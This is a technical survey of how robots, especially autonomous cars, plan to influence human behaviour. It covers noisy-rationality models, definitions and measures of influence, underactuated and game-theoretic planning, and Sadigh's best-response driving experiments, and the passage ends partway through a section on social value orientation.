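# Robots that influence human behaviour: optimisation frameworks and the assumptions behind existing methods

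## What does it mean for a robot to influence a person?

A robot that works near people changes how they behave. Drivers brake for an autonomous car that pulls in ahead of them, and pedestrians step aside for a robot in a corridor. Since the mid-2010s, researchers in human-robot interaction have treated this effect as something a robot can plan for. The robot predicts how a person will react to each of its possible actions, then picks the action with the predicted reaction that suits its task. This research draws on control theory, game theory and machine learning, and many of its examples come from driving.

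An autonomous car in the right-hand lane of a highway needs to move left, but a human driver is coming up from behind in the left lane. The driver will go past if the car waits, but will probably slow down and leave a gap if the car edges over the line.

The *state* describes the scene at one moment, here the position, heading and speed of both cars. An *action* is what an agent does next, such as a steering angle and an acceleration. The next state depends on both agents' actions, so the robot only partly controls the scene. A *reward function* scores states. The autonomous car's might add points for distance covered and subtract points for coming too close to the other car, with adjustable weights θ that set how much speed counts relative to safety. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for each situation. The *planning horizon* is the number of time steps over which the robot adds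 up its reward. Its length matters because a driver who brakes within a two-second horizon may lose patience over a horizon that spans fifty merges.

If a robot can observe the full state, and the next state depends only on the current state and the actions taken in it, the robot faces a Markov decision process (MDP). Robots that interact with people can rarely observe the full state. A self-driving car can track another car with cameras, for example, but it can't sense whether the driver is in a hurry. A decision problem with hidden parts is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the robot works from a *belief*, a probability distribution over whatever it cannot observe. Suppose the self-driving car starts with even odds that the other driver is aggressive, and that aggressive drivers close the gap 80% of the time and defensive drivers 20% of the time. If the driver closes the gap,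 Bayes' rule raises the car's probability of "aggressive" from 50% to 80%. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, use the same kind of update for goals instead of driving styles, and their robots steer people towards situations where their next move reveals their goal.

### Noisy rationality

That update needs a figure for how likely a given driver is to do a given thing. The usual source is *noisy rationality*, also known as the Boltzmann model: P(action) is proportional to exp(β × reward). Written out in full,

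P(a) = exp(β · R(a)) / Σ exp(β · R(a′)),

where the sum runs over every action a′ open to the person. R(a) is the person's own reward for action a or, in a task of many steps, the total they can expect from that action onwards. The number β sets how reliably people choose well. At β = 0, as *Impact of Attitude and Bounded Rationality on Collective Behavioral Transitions* (2026) puts it for a choice between two options, people pick at random with equal probability, and as β grows without limit they always take the better one. If braking is worth 2 to the driver and speeding up is worth 1, then β = 1 gives a 73% chance of braking and β = 5 gives more than 99%.

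β means nothing apart from the units of reward. Choice probabilities depend on β times differences in reward, a point that *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) makes explicit, so multiplying every reward by ten and dividing β by ten leaves the predicted driver exactly as before. A β of 5 in one experiment and 0.5 in another may describe equally careful people.

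*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) proves that the exponential follows from two axioms. The first, monotonicity, is roughly that better actions get more probability. The second, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that the odds between two actions stay the same whatever other actions are available. Independence is easy to doubt in driving. If braking and speeding up are equally good, the model gives each a probability of one half. If braking is instead listed as two actions, "brake gently" and "brake slightly less gently", and all three actions are equally good, the predicted chance of braking rises to two thirds, although nothing about the driver has changed.

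The formula also doesn't describe learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), which traces the model to work by Luce in 1959, treats it as a model of failure to optimise. To represent a driver who gets better at handling the robot, a designer has to add, for example, a β that rises over time or reward estimates that improve. The formula's errors are also random. ASU RISE Lab's guide to models of human decisions distinguishes people whose errors are biased in one direction, for instance because they treat losses and gains differently. Changing β makes such people more or less erratic in the model but doesn't reproduce their bias.

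### Influence by design and by action

*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways a robot can purposely change what people do. The robot can influence them by design, through features such as appearance, voice and posture, or by action, through the behaviour it selects.

A recent example of influence by design is *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, 2026), which compared an animated version of the humanoid robot Pepper with a stationary one. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, 50 men each talked with one version. A hidden operator ran both from the same script, but only the animated Pepper gestured, nodded and made eye contact. The researchers counted how often participants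 changed a decision to match the robot's suggestion. People engaged more with the animated robot, but its influence fell by more than half once it began to interrupt and argue illogically. *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) reports that errors reduced the robot's influence whether or not it was expressive.

The experimenters decided which Pepper each man would meet before he sat down, so the experiment compares designs. A nod could also be influence by action if the robot timed it by predicting its effect on the listener. The merging car makes this kind of choice using only its steering and speed. From here on, this report covers such choices.

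### A definition in two parts

Sagheb and colleagues limit influence to settings where each of two agents' rewards depends on what the other does. For example, a collision between two cars lowers both drivers' rewards. The agents may share a goal, compete, or do some of both. Each knows its own reward parameters but not the other's, and both can see the state and each other's past actions.

Within that setting the robot has a baseline policy and so does the person. A new robot policy is influential if it meets two conditions:

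- The new policy has a higher expected total reward than the robot's baseline policy.
- The person, when interacting with the new policy, follows a policy different from their own baseline.

In an example from Sagheb and colleagues, a robot car's task is to keep a human driver at a safe speed. Under the baseline policy, the robot car stays in the right lane while the driver speeds in the left. Under the new policy, it merges in front of the driver, who starts driving defensively, and the robot's reward increases. A change in behaviour must increase the reward to count as influence because people change in many ways around robots, and many of those changes are irrelevant to the task.

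Whether a robot's behaviour counts as influence depends on the baseline policy it is compared against. An assertive merge counts if the baseline car never leaves its lane, but not if the baseline car already merges assertively, because the manoeuvre then gains nothing. If the baseline is bad enough, almost any competent policy will pass the reward condition. The definition does not specify a baseline, so a claim that a robot "influences" people is incomplete unless it names the one used.

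The only reward in the definition of influence is the robot's. In one experiment by Sagheb and colleagues, the autonomous car earned reward for slowing the human driver, while the driver scored points for moving forward. If the car succeeds in slowing the driver, that fully meets the definition, whether or not the driver benefits.

The more serious gap is that the formal conditions include neither cause nor intent, although the paper's abstract calls influence "intentional change" and its introduction describes robots that *cause* a shift in behaviour. Suppose the baseline car earns 10. A new policy drives faster, which gains it 5, and annoys the human driver into tailgating, which loses it 2. The car now earns 13 and the driver behaves differently, so both conditions hold, even though the change in the driver lowered the car's earnings. For the gain to come *through* the person, the robot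 has to earn more with the changed driver than the same policy would have earned if the driver had carried on as before. Here it earns less, 13 instead of 15, so adding this comparison would rule the case out.

Defining influence as a change in a person's policy is also too narrow if "policy" is read literally. Sagheb and colleagues define a policy as a map from the whole history of states and actions to the next action. A driver who always brakes when someone cuts in has the same policy whether or not the robot merges. On the literal reading, a robot that merges in front of this driver does not influence them, even though the driver slows down and the robot benefits. That cannot be the intended reading, because the same paper describes a family of methods as influential even though they assume people respond by a fixed rule. Influence is better defined as a change in what the person *does*,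 caused by the robot's actions and helpful to its task. A change in the rule behind the person's responses is a further and stronger effect.

### Measures that count any change

Other researchers drop the reward condition and simply measure how much one agent's behaviour shifts with another's. Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, trained a model on logged driving to forecast a car's path twice, once knowing another car's future path and once without it. Their degree of influence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two forecasts, a number that is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they part:

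D_KL[ p(B's path | A's path) ‖ p(B's path) ].

If car A plans to change lanes in front of car B, the score rises whether the forecast for B shifts towards braking or towards speeding up to close the gap. Suppose the model gives B a 50% chance of braking when it isn't given A's plan. The divergence is 0.37 (in natural logarithms) whether the plan raises that chance to 90% or lowers it to 10%. A robot that wants to merge needs B to brake, so the score doesn't show whether its plan is likely to succeed.

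Tolstaya and colleagues also average the score over all the paths A might take, which gives the mutual information between the two futures. Mutual information is symmetric, so it cannot show who is influencing whom. Conditioning on a path is also different from causing it. If two cars in neighbouring lanes slow for the same red light, learning that one will brake sharpens the forecast for the other and raises the score, even though neither driver reacted to the other. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) makes the general point that conditioning a prediction on an action does not by itself identify how the world would respond to an action nobody took. This may partly explain why high scores are so common. In *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021), which applied the measure to the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, 73% of pairs of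 road users in the interactive set scored above 10, but so did 48% of pairs in the ordinary set.

Another approach considers how people would behave if the robot were absent. *Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation* (2023) scores each nearby road user by the difference between the paths predicted with the robot car present and with it absent. *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (2019) uses similar reasoning for merging and attributes all of the change to the robot. It calls this assumption "a useful approximation" and acknowledges that a real driver may be braking for someone three cars ahead.

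Removal can also miss real influence. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) describes an autonomous car waiting to turn left while two other cars approach. If either one is removed, the autonomous car still waits for the other, so by this test neither matters. The paper measures what influences the autonomous car, but the same logic applies to the car's influence on others. It proposes adding each vehicle singly to an empty road, where both turn out to matter. This baseline can miss influence too, because a vehicle that matters only in combination with others would score zero.

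*Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios* (Ding, Veer and colleagues, 2025) splits these measures into three parts: the way of altering the scene, the model that predicts what follows, and the distance between the two predictions. It varies each part on one set of driving logs and compares the resulting rankings with those of a model trained on five annotators' judgements of which scenes were more interactive. With one prediction model, switching from plain distance between predicted paths to the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other, raised the average rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.81. With the weakest prediction model, the correlation was 0.60. Replacing a car's past movements generally worked better than altering its future ones. These results measure agreement with people's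 sense of what looks interactive and do not show that one driver influenced another.

*Identifying Influential Actions in Human-Robot Interactions* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures the influence of single actions. An operator drove a robot back and forth and turned it on the spot during casual conversations with six people, producing about 15 minutes of data. The researchers measured influence with transfer entropy, which is how much the robot's recent movements reduce uncertainty about its distance to the person a moment later, beyond what the earlier distances already do. This means comparing two predictions of that distance. Because the robot's own motion changes the distance, both predictions include its last half-second of movement, and only one includes the 1.5 seconds before that. In the two clearest patterns, people stepped back after the robot finished moving closer and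 stepped forward as soon as it began to retreat.

Unlike mutual information, transfer entropy has a direction, here from robot to person. It still doesn't measure whether the step back helped the robot. It also ties influence to predictability, so a lurch that left someone undecided between two responses would not count as influence, because it would raise uncertainty.

Baldo, Castri and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Social Navigation Signals in Corridor Scenarios*, show that a plain comparison of success rates can mislead. Their simulated robot could flash a light to ask pedestrians to make way. Over 100 runs, it got through 63% of the time when it signalled and 84% when it did not, a difference of −21 percentage points that makes the light look harmful. But the robot signalled only when the gap looked narrow, and sometimes the gap was narrow because of suitcases,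 which a light cannot move. Suitcases were present in half of the runs with a signal and in 16% of those without.

Separating the runs with suitcases from those without reverses the result. In a clear corridor, the robot succeeded in 19 of 19 runs with the signal and 51 of 52 without it. Among suitcases, it succeeded in 5 of 19 runs with the signal and 1 of 10 without it. Weighted by how often suitcases appeared, these results give an estimated 6-percentage-point increase in success from signalling. The causal model that Baldo and colleagues used also lets the light affect success only by moving pedestrians, a link that the two-part definition lacks. They could be sure of this link because they had built the simulator, and their pedestrians always obeyed the light. The estimate depends heavily on six successful runs among the suitcases.

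## How is influence written as an optimisation problem?

When an autonomous car merges in front of a human driver, each is affected by what the other does, and neither can be sure of the other's goals. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, models this as a two-player game. At each step the robot receives a reward r_R(s, a_R, a_H; θ_R) and the person receives r_H(s, a_R, a_H; θ_H), where s is the state and a_R and a_H are the robot's and the person's actions. Each player tries to maximise its own total reward over the planning horizon. Because the players may not know each other's reward parameters θ, this is a game of *incomplete information*. Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, start from nearly the same game for robots that work with a person on a shared task, such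 as carrying a table.

### Why robots rarely solve the full game

The standard way to solve a game is to find a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of policies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own policy. For example, suppose a car can merge or wait and a driver can yield or hold speed, with invented payoffs. The car gets 3 if it merges and the driver yields, −10 if it merges and the driver holds speed, and 0 if it waits. If the car merges, yielding is worth 4 more to the driver than holding speed, but if the car waits, the driver slightly prefers to hold speed.

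The game has one equilibrium in which the car merges and the driver yields, and another in which the car waits and the driver holds speed, since merging would then reduce the car's reward by 10. A car that knows both reward functions still can't tell from the game alone which equilibrium the driver has in mind. Nikolaidis and colleagues point out that most real problems have several equilibria even when both players share one reward function, and that without a way to signal, neither player knows which one the other will choose. For example, two people who meet in a narrow corridor both want to get past, but they sometimes step to the same side.

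This merge takes a minute to solve by hand, but the work grows quickly with the number of steps and with how much is hidden from each player. Garrido-Merchán calculates in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) that an agent with two possible actions and two possible observations per step can have 1,048,576 different histories of length ten. A policy that uses the whole history has to give an action for each. Even in one-shot games between two players, finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, so computer scientists widely believe that no efficient general algorithm exists.

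Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved a stronger result for two or more agents that share a reward but have separate, partial views of the state. Planning for them is NEXP-complete, so no algorithm can solve the problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size. In the proof, two agents each learn one position on a grid that is exponentially larger than the description of the problem, and each must name a tile to put there without communicating. They can be certain of avoiding a penalty only if their policies together describe a correct tiling of the whole grid.

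That theorem covers worst cases in which the agents receive separate observations. In the setting of Sagheb and colleagues, only the reward parameters are hidden, so the theorem doesn't establish how hard their game is. Still, a real car has to choose from a continuous range of steering angles and accelerations in a fraction of a second.

A more basic objection is that the solution would predict people's behaviour poorly even if a robot could compute it. A driver who solved the game would have to consider what the car believes about the driver's θ, what the car believes the driver believes about the car's θ, and so on without end. Dragan argues that people don't make everyday decisions this way.

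One remedy is to cut the regress off. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), which deals with robots that infer what a user wants, stops after four levels of reasoning. At the first level, an imagined person pursues a goal without thinking about the robot. At the second, an imagined robot learns from that person's actions. At the third, a person picks actions that will teach this imagined robot. At the fourth, the real robot treats its user as that teacher.

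### Replacing the person with a model

Most research on influence cuts the regress even shorter. Nikolaidis (2017), in a thesis also called *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, replaces the search for equilibria with assumptions about how people behave. Sagheb and colleagues write the resulting problem in a form that covers many existing methods:

choose a_R to maximise R_R(s, a_R, g(s, a_R)).

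Here a_R is the robot's whole sequence of actions up to the horizon, and R_R is its total reward. The human model g takes the starting state s and the robot's plan and predicts the actions the person will take in response. This turns a game with two decision-makers into a planning problem with one. To score a plan, the robot predicts the person's response with g, simulates both sets of actions forward from s, and adds up its own reward. It scores other plans the same way and chooses the one with the highest total.

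Engineers call a machine *underactuated* if it has fewer motors than ways of moving. Dragan and Nikolaidis and colleagues apply the term to a robot and a person together, since the robot controls its own actions directly but can influence the person's actions only through how the person reacts to it.

Two simpler planners show what the human model adds. If the planner assumes the driver will hold speed whatever the car does, it treats the driver as a moving obstacle. Merging then scores −10, so the car waits for as long as the traffic keeps coming. If the planner instead chooses the best pair of actions for the car and the driver, that pair is "merge" and "yield", so the car merges in front of anyone. An underactuated planner falls between these extremes because it chooses only the car's action, and g gives the driver's action in response.

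Influence then appears without anyone asking for it. For small changes to a plan, the chain rule splits the effect on the robot's reward into two parts:

dR_R/da_R = ∂R_R/∂a_R + (∂R_R/∂a_H) · (∂g/∂a_R).

The first term is what the robot gains directly if the person's behaviour doesn't change. The second is what it gains through the person's reaction, and the two-part definition of influence leaves out this gain. The second term is zero if the robot's reward doesn't depend on the person or if the person is predicted not to react. Otherwise an optimiser will use it to increase the reward, even if the designer never thought about influence.

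Dragan describes a robot that hands objects to people. Its reward is the person's comfort, both when they take the object and when they put it down. People tend to take a mug with whichever grip is most comfortable at the handover, even if they then have to twist their arm or change grip to set it on a shelf. If the robot's model of the person includes this short-sightedness, it holds the mug so that the most comfortable grip at the handover also works well at the shelf. The robot is not rewarded for changing how people grasp things.

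The optimiser exploits whatever g predicts, including its mistakes. Giving g the robot's entire plan is questionable. Dragan acknowledges that the simpler models give the person access to this plan, whereas a real driver sees only the first drift towards the line and has to guess the rest. The reduction also treats the person as part of the robot's environment. Garrido-Merchán notes that this is exact when the other agent's policy stays fixed but fails when that agent is learning, as drivers may do when they repeatedly encounter the same kind of car.

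### The merge with a noisy driver

If the driver is only noisily rational, g returns probabilities instead of a single action, and the car maximises its expected reward. After a merge, yielding is worth 4 more to the driver than holding speed, so the Boltzmann formula gives

P(yield) = 1 / (1 + exp(−4β)),

and merging is worth 3 × P(yield) − 10 × (1 − P(yield)) to the car.

| β | Chance that the driver yields | Expected reward for merging | Car's choice |
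|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 2.77 | merge |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.45 | merge |
| 0.30 | 0.77 | about 0 | either |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | −1.03 | wait |
| 0 | 0.50 | −3.50 | wait |

Merging breaks even when the driver yields with probability 10/13, which happens at β = ln(10/3)/4 ≈ 0.30. The rewards are the same in every row, so whether the car tries to influence the driver depends only on its estimate of β.

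Overestimating β and underestimating it lead to different losses. A car that assumes β = 1 when it is actually 0.2 will merge and lose 1.03 on average, while a car that assumes 0.2 when it is actually 1 will wait and forgo 2.77. With these numbers, excessive caution loses more, although it results in delay, whereas excessive boldness results in near misses or collisions. A designer who thinks −10 understates the harm of a collision would reach a different conclusion.

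Each method combines an objective R_R, a human model g, and a solver that searches for the best a_R. Sagheb and colleagues find that existing methods use largely the same overall optimisation but differ in their human models. The objective deserves as much attention as the human model because it determines how far the robot will go to change someone's behaviour.

### Choosing the objective

The merging car's objective covers only its own task. The objective includes no extra reward for making the driver brake, so the car influences the driver only when doing so helps with that task.

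A designer can instead reward the change itself. In the driving experiments by Sagheb and colleagues, the autonomous car's reward at each time step was

r_R = −(driver's speed) − 10 × (1 if there is a collision, otherwise 0).

The car's own progress doesn't appear. The car also assumed that the driver gained one point for each unit of speed and lost 100 for a collision. Relative to speed, a collision therefore carried ten times as much weight in the driver's modelled reward as in the car's, so the car had good reason to expect the driver to back down.

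A small reward for influence can change the car's decision in the invented merge example. At β = 0.2 the car waits, but a bonus of 1.5 whenever the driver yields to a merge makes merging just worthwhile. The merge is no safer than before, since the driver still fails to yield 31% of the time.

The objective can also reward changes that aren't physical. Dragan describes a car whose objective adds λ times the expected drop in its uncertainty about the driver's θ, where λ sets the weight of information relative to progress. The car edges towards the next lane partly because attentive and distracted drivers will react differently. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) describes a robot car that weighs influence against the driver's trust. In a user study, people trusted it significantly more than robots that pursued influence alone, and it avoided the loss of task performance seen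 in robots designed only for trust. An objective can also include the person's reward, so that the robot accounts for how much its influence reduces it.

In *An Optimal Control Framework for Influencing Human Driving Behavior in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, Chari, Chen and colleagues (2023) make the change in the driver's behaviour a requirement instead of a source of reward. They define the desired behaviour with a function ψ of the state, which is zero or positive when the driver complies. For a speed limit, ψ = v_max − v_H, where v_H is the driver's speed. The robot cars minimise their effort by choosing, among all the accelerations that meet the requirement, those with the smallest sum of squares.

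A driver who is already speeding can't comply instantly. The researchers therefore use a *control barrier function*, a tool that engineers often use to keep vehicles out of dangerous states. In its simplest form it demands that

dψ/dt + pψ ≥ 0,

where p is a positive number that the designer picks. Suppose the driver is doing 35 metres per second, the limit is 30 and p is 0.1 per second. Then ψ = −5, and the driver must initially slow by at least 0.5 metres per second every second. The required braking eases off as the excess shrinks, and after ten seconds the driver is at most 1.8 metres per second over the limit.

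The robot car can't press the driver's brake pedal, so this demand has to pass through a human model. Chari and colleagues use the intelligent driver model, a formula for how drivers follow the car ahead:

acceleration = a_max × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²].

Here a_max is the driver's maximum acceleration, v is their speed and v₀ is the speed they would like. The gap to the car in front is s, and s* is the gap they want, which grows with their speed and with how fast they are closing in. If a robot car slows down ahead of the driver, s shrinks, s* grows and the formula predicts braking. Differentiating the formula shows how the robot's acceleration affects the driver's, so the requirement on the driver can be written as a linear inequality on the robot's controls.

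Requiring influence can lead to different behaviour from rewarding it when influence causes a large loss. Suppose the merging car must make the driver yield with probability at least 0.6, and the driver rarely yields unless the car merges. At β = 0.2, merging satisfies the requirement and waiting doesn't, so the car merges despite an expected loss of 1.03. If influence were rewarded instead, the car could wait when the reward didn't make up for the loss.

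The requirement may also be impossible to meet. Chari and colleagues assume that some permitted acceleration always satisfies their inequalities, and they leave ensuring this to other methods. Their use of the word "safety" may also mislead readers. In their framework, a state is "safe" when the driver behaves as the designer wants, so a guarantee of reaching a safe state doesn't rule out collisions. Collision avoidance would need its own constraint.

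They tested the method in simulation, including two case studies of 100 trials each. In one, robot cars steered drivers into three lanes according to their preferred speeds, and average speed was significantly higher after 120 seconds than at the start. The study didn't include traffic left alone for comparison, so it can't show how much of the increase came from the robots' influence. In the other, which has a better comparison, a tailgater's driving had significantly less jerk (sudden change in acceleration) behind a robot car using the method than behind one driving normally. But the simulated drivers in both studies followed the intelligent driver model, with some random noise, and the controller relied on the same model. Real drivers might behave differently; a tailgater might sound the horn or swerve around the robot car.

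### Choosing the human model

The car-following formula is one possible g. Sagheb and colleagues sort most other choices of g into two families. In one, the person maximises a reward function, often by giving a best response to the robot's plan. In the other, the person's behaviour depends on a latent strategy z, such as aggressive or defensive driving, and z changes in response to the robot.

Nikolaidis and colleagues group their methods by whether the robot can influence what the person does. In two of them, the person's policy doesn't depend on the robot's actions, and the robot learns the person's preferences and adapts to them. In a third, the person watches the robot's recent actions, guesses what plan it is following, and may switch to that plan, so the robot can guide the person as well as adapt to them. This model limits the person's memory to the last k steps because people forget.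 The limit also means the robot doesn't have to plan over an ever-growing history.

Whatever the family, the robot has to estimate the model's parameters, and watching people choose doesn't always determine them. Suppose a driver yields to 73% of merging cars. This fits a driver with β = 1 whose reward for yielding is 1 higher than for holding speed, but it also fits one with β = 0.25 whose reward for yielding is 4 higher. The driver may be fairly reliable with a mild preference, or erratic with a strong one. The predicted chance of yielding depends only on β times the difference in reward, so no number of identical merges will separate these explanations.

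The ambiguity doesn't affect that particular merge, because merging is worth about −0.5 under either explanation and the car waits. It matters once the car changes the situation. Suppose the car can leave more room as it merges, which makes yielding worth an extra 0.5 to the driver. The reliable driver's chance of yielding rises to 82%, so merging becomes worth 0.63 and the car should go. The erratic driver's chance rises only to 75%, so merging is still worth −0.19 and the car should wait.

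The car could tell the two drivers apart by observing merges with different amounts of room, if it knows how much they value the extra room. If that value is also unknown, it can be scaled up along with the driver's other preferences, and the car again can't distinguish the two drivers. Many methods avoid the problem by fixing β in advance, or by leaving it out of the formula, which is the same as setting it to 1. The rewards they infer are then correct only relative to that choice of β.

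### Choosing the solver

When each side has only two actions, as in the merge above, the solver can compare every option. Real plans have too many possibilities for that. Chari and colleagues keep the search easy by using a quadratic objective and constraints that are linear in the robots' controls. This makes the problem a quadratic program, a standard type that computers solve quickly, and they solve a new one at every time step.

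Other methods use receding-horizon planning. The robot optimises a sequence of actions for the next several seconds, carries out the first, observes what the person did and plans again. Replanning helped in a study that Dragan summarises, in which 234 people each worked on a computer with a simulated robot to visit a set of points by a short route. One version of the robot assumed the person was a perfect collaborator, computed the best joint plan and stuck to its own half. A second version made the same assumption but recomputed the joint plan each time the person reached a point, and its teams finished significantly faster. A third version, which also predicted the person's next target, did better still.

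The first two robots had the same flawed model of their partner, so the difference between them must come from replanning. Replanning helps when an error shows up early enough to correct. A car that has begun to edge over the line can still pull back if the other driver speeds up, but once it is fully in the lane, it may not have room to do so.

Many solvers improve a plan by small adjustments and can get stuck in a poor local optimum. For example, if the car's current plan is to stay in its lane, drifting a few centimetres to the left slightly lowers its score for lane-keeping and isn't enough to make the driver yield, so the solver rejects the change. It never reaches the full merge, which would score higher. Dragan lists escaping such optima, and doing so in real time, among the difficulties that grow as models of people become more complex.

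The choice of human model can make the search easier. If the robot commits to a policy first and the person then gives a best response, the robot's optimal commitment in a one-shot game can be computed in polynomial time, according to Garrido-Merchán, by solving one linear program for each action open to the person. The problem becomes NP-hard when the person may be one of several types, for example when the driver behind a self-driving car could be either patient or in a hurry.

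## What if the person is assumed to respond optimally to the robot?

One family of human models assumes that the driver knows what the autonomous car is about to do and chooses the best response, which is the behaviour that earns the driver the most reward given the car's action. The merge then becomes a leader-follower (Stackelberg) game in which the car moves first.

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a planner on this assumption. Their car merged in front of drivers to slow them down, blocked two lanes so that they moved to a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that they went first. These manoeuvres came out of the optimisation and were not programmed as signals. Sadigh's thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), describes the method and the experiments at greater length.

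### Learning the driver's reward

To compute a best response, the car needs the driver's reward function. Sadigh writes it as a weighted sum of features,

r_H(s, a_R, a_H) = θ · f(s, a_R, a_H).

The five features in f measure the driver's distance from the edges of the road, distance from the middle of the lane, speed relative to the limit, heading, and closeness to the robot car. The closeness feature extends further along the robot car's heading than to its sides, so being ten metres behind the robot car counts as riskier than being ten metres to its left.

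People can't easily state such weights, so Sadigh inferred them by *inverse reinforcement learning*, which estimates a reward function from observed behaviour. One person drove in a simulator among autonomous cars that followed precomputed routes. An algorithm then searched for the θ that made this driving most probable under the Boltzmann model with β = 1.

Suppose a driver can give up 2 units of speed to gain 1 unit of room, and does so nine times out of ten. The model fits this behaviour if θ_room − 2θ_speed = ln 9, or about 2.2. This choice fixes only that combination of the weights, but choices with other trade-offs can determine each weight. Because people rarely drive perfectly, Sadigh used a version of the method that requires only that each demonstration be better than small variations on it.

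### Planning through the driver's response

The car now solves one optimisation problem inside another:

a_H*(s, a_R) = argmax over a_H of R_H(s, a_R, a_H)

a_R* = argmax over a_R of R_R(s, a_R, a_H*(s, a_R)).

The first line is the driver's problem and the second is the car's. Whenever the car considers a different plan, it has to solve the driver's problem again. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, still lists this nesting as a drawback of the approach.

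To search efficiently, the car improves its plan by following the gradient of its reward. The difficult part of that gradient is ∂a_H*/∂a_R, the change in the driver's best response when the plan changes slightly, because a_H* has no formula of its own. Sadigh gets around this with implicit differentiation. At the driver's optimum, no small change in a_H improves R_H, so ∂R_H/∂a_H = 0. This must stay true as the plan changes, so its derivative with respect to a_R is also zero. Rearranging gives

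∂a_H*/∂a_R = −[∂²R_H/∂a_H²]⁻¹ · ∂²R_H/∂a_H∂a_R.

In a simple invented case, the car chooses how far over the line to move, u, and the driver chooses how hard to brake, b. The driver dislikes braking, with weight c, and dislikes braking too little or too much for the intrusion, with weight d:

R_H = −½cb² − ½d(u − b)².

The second derivative with respect to b is −(c + d) and the mixed derivative is d, so the formula gives a response of d/(c + d). If c = 1 and d = 3, each extra unit of intrusion produces 0.75 units of braking. With the weights swapped, it produces only 0.25. The car therefore has the most influence over drivers who care most about keeping a safe distance.

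The formula tracks one optimum as it shifts. If a driver could either brake or accelerate past the car, R_H has two peaks, and the formula does not show when the driver would switch between them.

The car passes the gradient to L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that uses earlier gradients to estimate the curvature of the reward. The car replans after every step, and Sadigh reports that this runs in near real time.

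This method allows for noise in the driver's choices when learning θ, but when planning, it predicts only the driver's single best response, as if β were infinite. In the invented merge from earlier, yielding is the more likely response at any β above zero, so this planner would always merge, even when the driver is so erratic that waiting is better. Sadigh calls planning with a probabilistic model of the driver an important next step.

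### The driving experiments

Ten people with at least two years' driving experience drove with a steering wheel and pedals in a simulator that showed the road from above. In the control condition, the robot car's reward resembled the learned human reward, so the car tried to drive fast and avoid collisions. In the experimental condition, Sadigh added a term to the robot's reward for a particular effect on the driver.

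In the first scenario, the two cars started in separate lanes and the extra term was minus the square of the driver's speed. The robot car pulled in front, and drivers' squared speed was significantly lower than in the control condition (F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001).

The second scenario began with the robot car ahead of the driver in the same lane. One version of the car's extra reward favoured the driver being further left, and another favoured further right. The car straddled two lanes, with a third lane open to the driver. Compared with the control condition, drivers moved further left when the reward favoured the left (p < 0.0001) and further right when it favoured the right (p < 0.001).

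In the third scenario, the cars met at an intersection, and the robot car's reward was higher if the person crossed first. The robot car backed up a little instead of waiting, and significantly more people went first than in the control condition (χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001).

A human driver might back up to tell someone else to go. Dragan, a co-author of the 2016 study, describes the car's move as effectively a signal, but the planner didn't model signalling. It treated the driver as already knowing the car's whole plan, so backing up couldn't give the driver any new information. Backing up worked in the model because it left more room, which made crossing safer and so more rewarding for the simulated driver. The experiment doesn't show whether real drivers took the move as an invitation or just saw a bigger gap.

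The results are strong evidence that the car could influence these ten people's driving in a chosen direction, but weaker evidence for the best-response model, because the two conditions differed in the car's objective and not in how it predicted people. A car simply told to cut in front might have slowed drivers just as much. Real drivers also slowed down less neatly than a simulated driver who matched the model exactly, which is unsurprising because the reward function came from one person's driving.

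Sadigh acknowledges that the model would fail against an adversarial driver and that the work covers only one human driver at a time. The method also assumes that the car knows the driver's reward in advance, that the driver chooses almost optimally, that the driver can anticipate the car's plan, and that the driver remains a follower throughout. Later researchers have relaxed each of these assumptions in different ways.

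### Simultaneous play and selfish drivers

The choice of leader can decide the outcome even when the rewards stay the same. In the invented merge example, if the car leads, it merges and the driver yields. If the driver leads and would rather not have a car in front, they commit to holding their speed and the car waits.

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, argue that traffic often has no obvious leader. The first car to arrive at a four-way stop can lead, but cars merging into a busy lane have no such order. The researchers therefore model drivers as choosing simultaneously and look for a Nash equilibrium. The car could find one by repeatedly updating each side's plan to be the best response to the other's until neither changes. Because that may take too many rounds, they instead solve both sides' optimality conditions together. The solution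 is local, so in a merge with two equilibria, the solver's starting point can determine which one it finds.

They also drop the assumption that everyone has the same motives. Psychologists use *social value orientation* to describe how much weight a person gives to someone else's outcome. Schwarting and colleagues express it as an angle α:

utility = cos α × (own reward) + sin α × (other's reward).

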